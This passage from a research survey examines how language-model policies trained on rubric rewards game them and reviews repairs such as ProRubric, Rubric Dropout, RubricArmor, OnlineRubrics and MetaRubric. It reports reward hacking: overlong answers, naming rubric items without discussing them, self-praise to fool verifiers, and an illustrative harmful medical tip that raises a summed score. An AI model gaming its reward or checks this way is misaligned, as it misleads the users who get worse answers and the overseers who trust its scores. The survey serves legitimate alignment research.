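| End | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first, the policy gives up a little conciseness for a larger gain in completeness, and quality improves. Later it gives up a lot of conciseness for very little additional completeness. The reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar case, in which an online content recommender has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the objective included, users' total utility eventually fell below its starting level.

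In this example the damage stops at 10 because conciseness can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Changing the attributes far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A medical answer that isn't concise probably does limited harm, since a reader can give up, but one that gives dangerous advice could do far more.

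Rubrics fit the model imperfectly, because the model assumes that more of a listed attribute always raises the objective, whereas a policy that has met every criterion in a rubric has nothing left to gain. The trained policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment was far from that limit, meeting only about 43% of the criteria by weight. Their results also resemble the middle of the table more than the end. Conciseness fell a long way but not to the bottom of the scale, much as relevance fell without disappearing when Wu and colleagues removed it from their reward.

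The theory also shows that any gain in the objective is an equal gain in true quality if the machine must keep every unlisted attribute at its starting level and the objective values the listed ones correctly at that level. In the example, if conciseness stays at 5, the total for completeness and safety can rise only from 7 to about 7.07, and quality rises by the same amount, from 12 to about 12.07. A person who states an all-else-equal preference assumes that the unlisted attributes stay fixed, but a rubric reward doesn't enforce this. To enforce it, the designer would have to keep track of attributes that nobody had thought to list.

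## Repairs to criterion-based rewards and what they achieve

A rubric reward can go wrong in four ways: its list of criteria can lack an attribute, a criterion can apply under the wrong condition, a weight can be wrong, or the verifier can give the wrong verdict. Researchers have tried to repair these faults by changing how criteria combine, hiding some criteria during training, and correcting the list before or during training.

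### Making criteria hold together

When a reward adds up scores on separate criteria, a response can make up for a serious failure by meeting several easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the effect on medical answers. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a weighted sum, its *coverage* (the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its *appropriateness* (the score on separate criteria from physicians) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the advice to seek emergency care in a long answer.

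Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline partly on what rubrics leave out. To see what the sum itself encourages, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
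| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer that loses its key advice and gains an undiscussed medical term comes out about six points ahead.

*ProRubric*, the paper's repair, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or explaining which tests to expect. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

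reward = Σ W_k Π q_i / Σ W_k

Here W_k is the total weight of group k, and the product runs over the criteria in that group. Each q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i, or avoids the fault that criterion describes, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an answer warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and advises asking a pharmacist. The policy then adds, "It can also weaken your blood pressure tablets, so skip them on days when you take it."

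| Group | Criterion | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Met | Met |
| Safety | Advises asking a pharmacist first | 4 | Met | Met |
| Safety | Doesn't suggest skipping tablets | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Taking both | Says ibuprofen can weaken some tablets | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Taking both | Says how to time the two medicines | 3 | Not met | Met |
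| Taking both | Names another painkiller | 3 | Not met | Not met |

The harmful sentence raises the sum from 14/24 to 16/24, or from 0.58 to 0.67. When the criteria are grouped, the reward falls from 0.58 to 0, because the sentence makes the safety group incomplete and does not complete the other group. But the group scores are still added together. If the sentence completed the other group, and that group weighed more than the safety group, the policy would again gain by adding the sentence.

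ProRubric also rewrites each group as a paragraph with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which a response gets no credit for that group. These clauses can cover faults that the original list left out.

The researchers trained the same model on several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
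| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall rating guided by the full list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none, and tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. The overall rating did as well as ProRubric, so an all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall rating guided by a rubric worked better than summing the scores for each criterion.

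A missing attribute may have mattered about as much as the sum. When the researchers kept the sum but added a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness rose to 34.2. They don't count this criterion as part of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria test.

With every version in the table, the model still scored far lower on appropriateness than it did before training. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The problem also varies by subject. On a different measure of appropriateness, training on the sum improved creative and practical writing, while in science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them helped little.

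### Hiding some criteria at each step

A policy can also learn habits that score well on fixed rubrics. If many rubrics reward a "well-organized" answer, for example, it can learn to open every reply with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such habits earn reward less reliably by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, since GRPO compares them with one another.

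To see what this changes, write an answer's lead over its group as Σ w_k δ_k, where δ_k is the difference between its verdict on criterion k and the group's average. If each criterion disappears independently with probability f, the average lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, which GRPO's rescaling largely cancels. But the lead also acquires a variance of

f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria hidden at random, both leads average two points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from an advantage that depends on one criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition for the method and don't claim to have shown that it explains the results.

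One study trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested them every 20 steps on prompts from other datasets. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the same answers. With full rubrics, the largest model's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined when judged by Claude, but kept rising to 72% when judged by GPT-4o-mini. In science, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half the criteria hidden, it peaked at 69.8% and ended near 53%.

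These are the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Model size | Medicine: none hidden | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: none hidden | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and did little to raise the peak. Anyone who can run the stronger judge every 20 steps could instead stop training near the peak. In science, stopping there would have gained more than dropout did.

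The researchers ran nearly every setting only once. When they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria hidden, its average fell from 26.2 to 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. Better evidence comes from a different group's paper, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026), which used dropout as a baseline for its own method and found gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four tests.

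Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can still reward a habit while the other is hidden. If the method independently hides each of two copies half the time, it hides both only a quarter of the time. *Block Dropout* therefore hides similar criteria together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from repeating the medical comparison. The earlier pair of runs in that setting favored ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

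Hiding criteria can't add an attribute that the rubric lacks. In the sweep of medical runs, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than hiding none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

### Attacking the list before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RubricArmor to correct a rubric before any policy trains on it. The method mainly targets attributes missing from the rubric. For example, if a user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

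RubricArmor searches for answers like this in a loop:

1. A language model, the attacker, writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the user, and describes its defect.
2. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

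The loop runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted revision. For the ibuprofen question, the attacker might write an otherwise accurate answer that suggests skipping blood pressure tablets. The repair model could then add the criterion the rubric's author forgot.

On nine sets of response pairs with known winners, the original rubrics averaged 70.1% accuracy, the best competing method 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics 77.1%. Most of the gain over the original rubrics depended on the attacker writing actual answers with deliberate defects. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate ones. The repairs mostly replaced or sharpened existing criteria, so the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark.

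The repaired rubrics also produced somewhat better policies. Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on the original rubrics, and 33.6% after training on the repaired ones. On difficult health questions, which were unlike the training prompts, its average score rose from 28.9% before training to 29.6% with the original rubrics and 32.2% with the repaired ones.

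Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the original rubrics and also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If the model lacks the medical knowledge to identify a piece of advice as dangerous, it is unlikely to use that advice in an attack or flag it as a defect. The quality judge can also wrongly add a criterion that penalizes good answers.

### Adding criteria during training

Some faults in a reward appear only once a policy is trained against it. For instance, policies have learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant, which can fool a verifier. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria as the policy changes. It pairs an answer from the current policy with one from a control model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A language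 model lists meaningful differences between the two answers that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and merges duplicates. Eight pairs per prompt yield about eight extra criteria, which count toward the reward in the next update.

This is a hybrid of holistic and decomposed feedback. The model reads two whole answers without being told which attributes to look for, so it can notice something that nobody listed. If the current policy's answer suggests skipping blood pressure tablets and the other answer doesn't, that difference can become a criterion. But the model outputs a list of attributes, and the final reward is still a sum of separate verdicts. The comparison also won't reveal the dangerous suggestion if both answers contain it.

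Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum, the error in the direction of each training update is at most

√E[‖∇ log π‖²] · Σ |w_missing|

The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and the second is the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing weights add up to 5, adding a missing criterion with weight 3 lowers the bound by 60%. The bound assumes that the verdicts and weights for the listed criteria are correct, so it doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad criterion.

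The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on prompts with human-written rubrics. These are its win rates:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Overall rating from a model | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Rubric plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
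| Rubric plus criteria from pairs, original model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Rubric plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers gave the best results, but adjusting for length cut their gain over the human-written rubric on AlpacaEval from about 8 points to about 3. The comparison with criteria drawn from single answers is also confounded, because the single answers came from the original model while the pairs included answers from the current policy. Some of the gain over single answers may therefore come from using the current policy's answers, which could reveal its new habits even if a model read them one at a time.

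The new criteria can be wrong too. One published example lists criteria about protecting nerve cells under a question about synthesizing a chemical, though this may be a mistake in the figure.

### Other uses of holistic judgments

Whole-response comparisons can also help set the criteria's weights because each choice rules out some possible values, as in Boutilier and colleagues' work on UCP-networks. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this idea to 80 human evaluators, using up to eight comparisons from each. If no weights fit all of a person's choices, a weighted sum of the criteria can't describe those choices. The paper concludes that weights that do fit still need testing against further judgments.

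Xia and colleagues use a holistic reward to fill gaps in the rubric, but first they adjust the rubric's weights. A rubric with ten criteria about facts and one about conciseness gives facts far more influence, so they group criteria by the quality they measure and apply GDPO's separate normalization to each group. They then weight the groups equally, though this is still the designer's choice. In late training, this raised the average score on a chat test from 67.4 to 72.5, compared with 69.5 for the better dropout setting.

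They then add a score from a reward model trained on whole-response comparisons, after subtracting the part that the rubric's scores can predict. Suppose an answer's rubric scores predict a holistic lead of 0.5 points, but the reward model's score puts the lead at 1.2. They rescale the extra 0.7 and use it as the score for whatever the rubric doesn't cover. They report better chat results with this method than with either reward alone or a simple sum of the two. However, the remainder can contain the reward model's errors as well as useful information. If the rubric doesn't cover length and the reward model scores long answers too highly, the subtraction leaves that bias in place.

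### Correcting the verdicts

A complete, well-weighted list of criteria still fails if the verifier gives credit for something an answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) measured this by taking 1,000 answers and deleting the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, so removing the required content made surprisingly little difference.

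In one repair, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, and the lowest is used. The scores cover whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. For example, suppose a criterion requires advice to ask a pharmacist. The answer "it's best to check first" might score 0.9 for satisfying the criterion but 0.2 for containing that advice, so it would earn at most 0.2.

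MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a version in which one relevant fact differs, such as a patient's age. Each version has its own rubric, so the policy has to learn which advice depends on that fact. Compared with training on a fixed judge, the full method raised accuracy on a test of medical research questions by 6 to 20 points, and scores on difficult health conversations by about 3. The method also revises criteria, adjusts weights and adds a question-answering reward, so these gains don't show how much the stricter verdicts contributed.

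### Which errors the repairs address

| Repair | Missing attribute | Wrong condition | Wrong weight | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Some, through failure clauses | Some, through grouping | Limits trade-offs within a group | No |
| Rubric Dropout | No | No | Limits reliance on one criterion | Makes errors harder to exploit |
| RubricArmor | Yes, before training | Only if an attack reveals it | No | Some, through clearer wording |
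| OnlineRubrics | Yes, during training | Only if a comparison reveals it | No | No |
| MetaRubric | Not directly | Yes, for facts in the prompt | Some, by shifting weight to frequent failures | Yes |

Preferences among wrong answers get the least attention. Grouping accuracy with completeness can prevent a wrong answer from earning credit for being thorough. But the patient in the CP-net example also prefers wrong answers to be short, and an all-or-nothing group gives every wrong answer a zero, regardless of length.

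Some of these studies used human judgments. Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, and the ProRubric researchers checked their main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against physicians' verdicts on other answers. The judge scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement where the average physician scored 0.65. Rezaei and colleagues used human grades to choose their verifier. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested weights on people's own choices, but for evaluating responses rather than training a policy.

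For ProRubric, Rubric Dropout, RubricArmor and OnlineRubrics, only models judged the trained policies' open-ended answers, and the choice of judge can reverse the result. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy's medical answers to the untrained model's in 67% of the comparisons with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.
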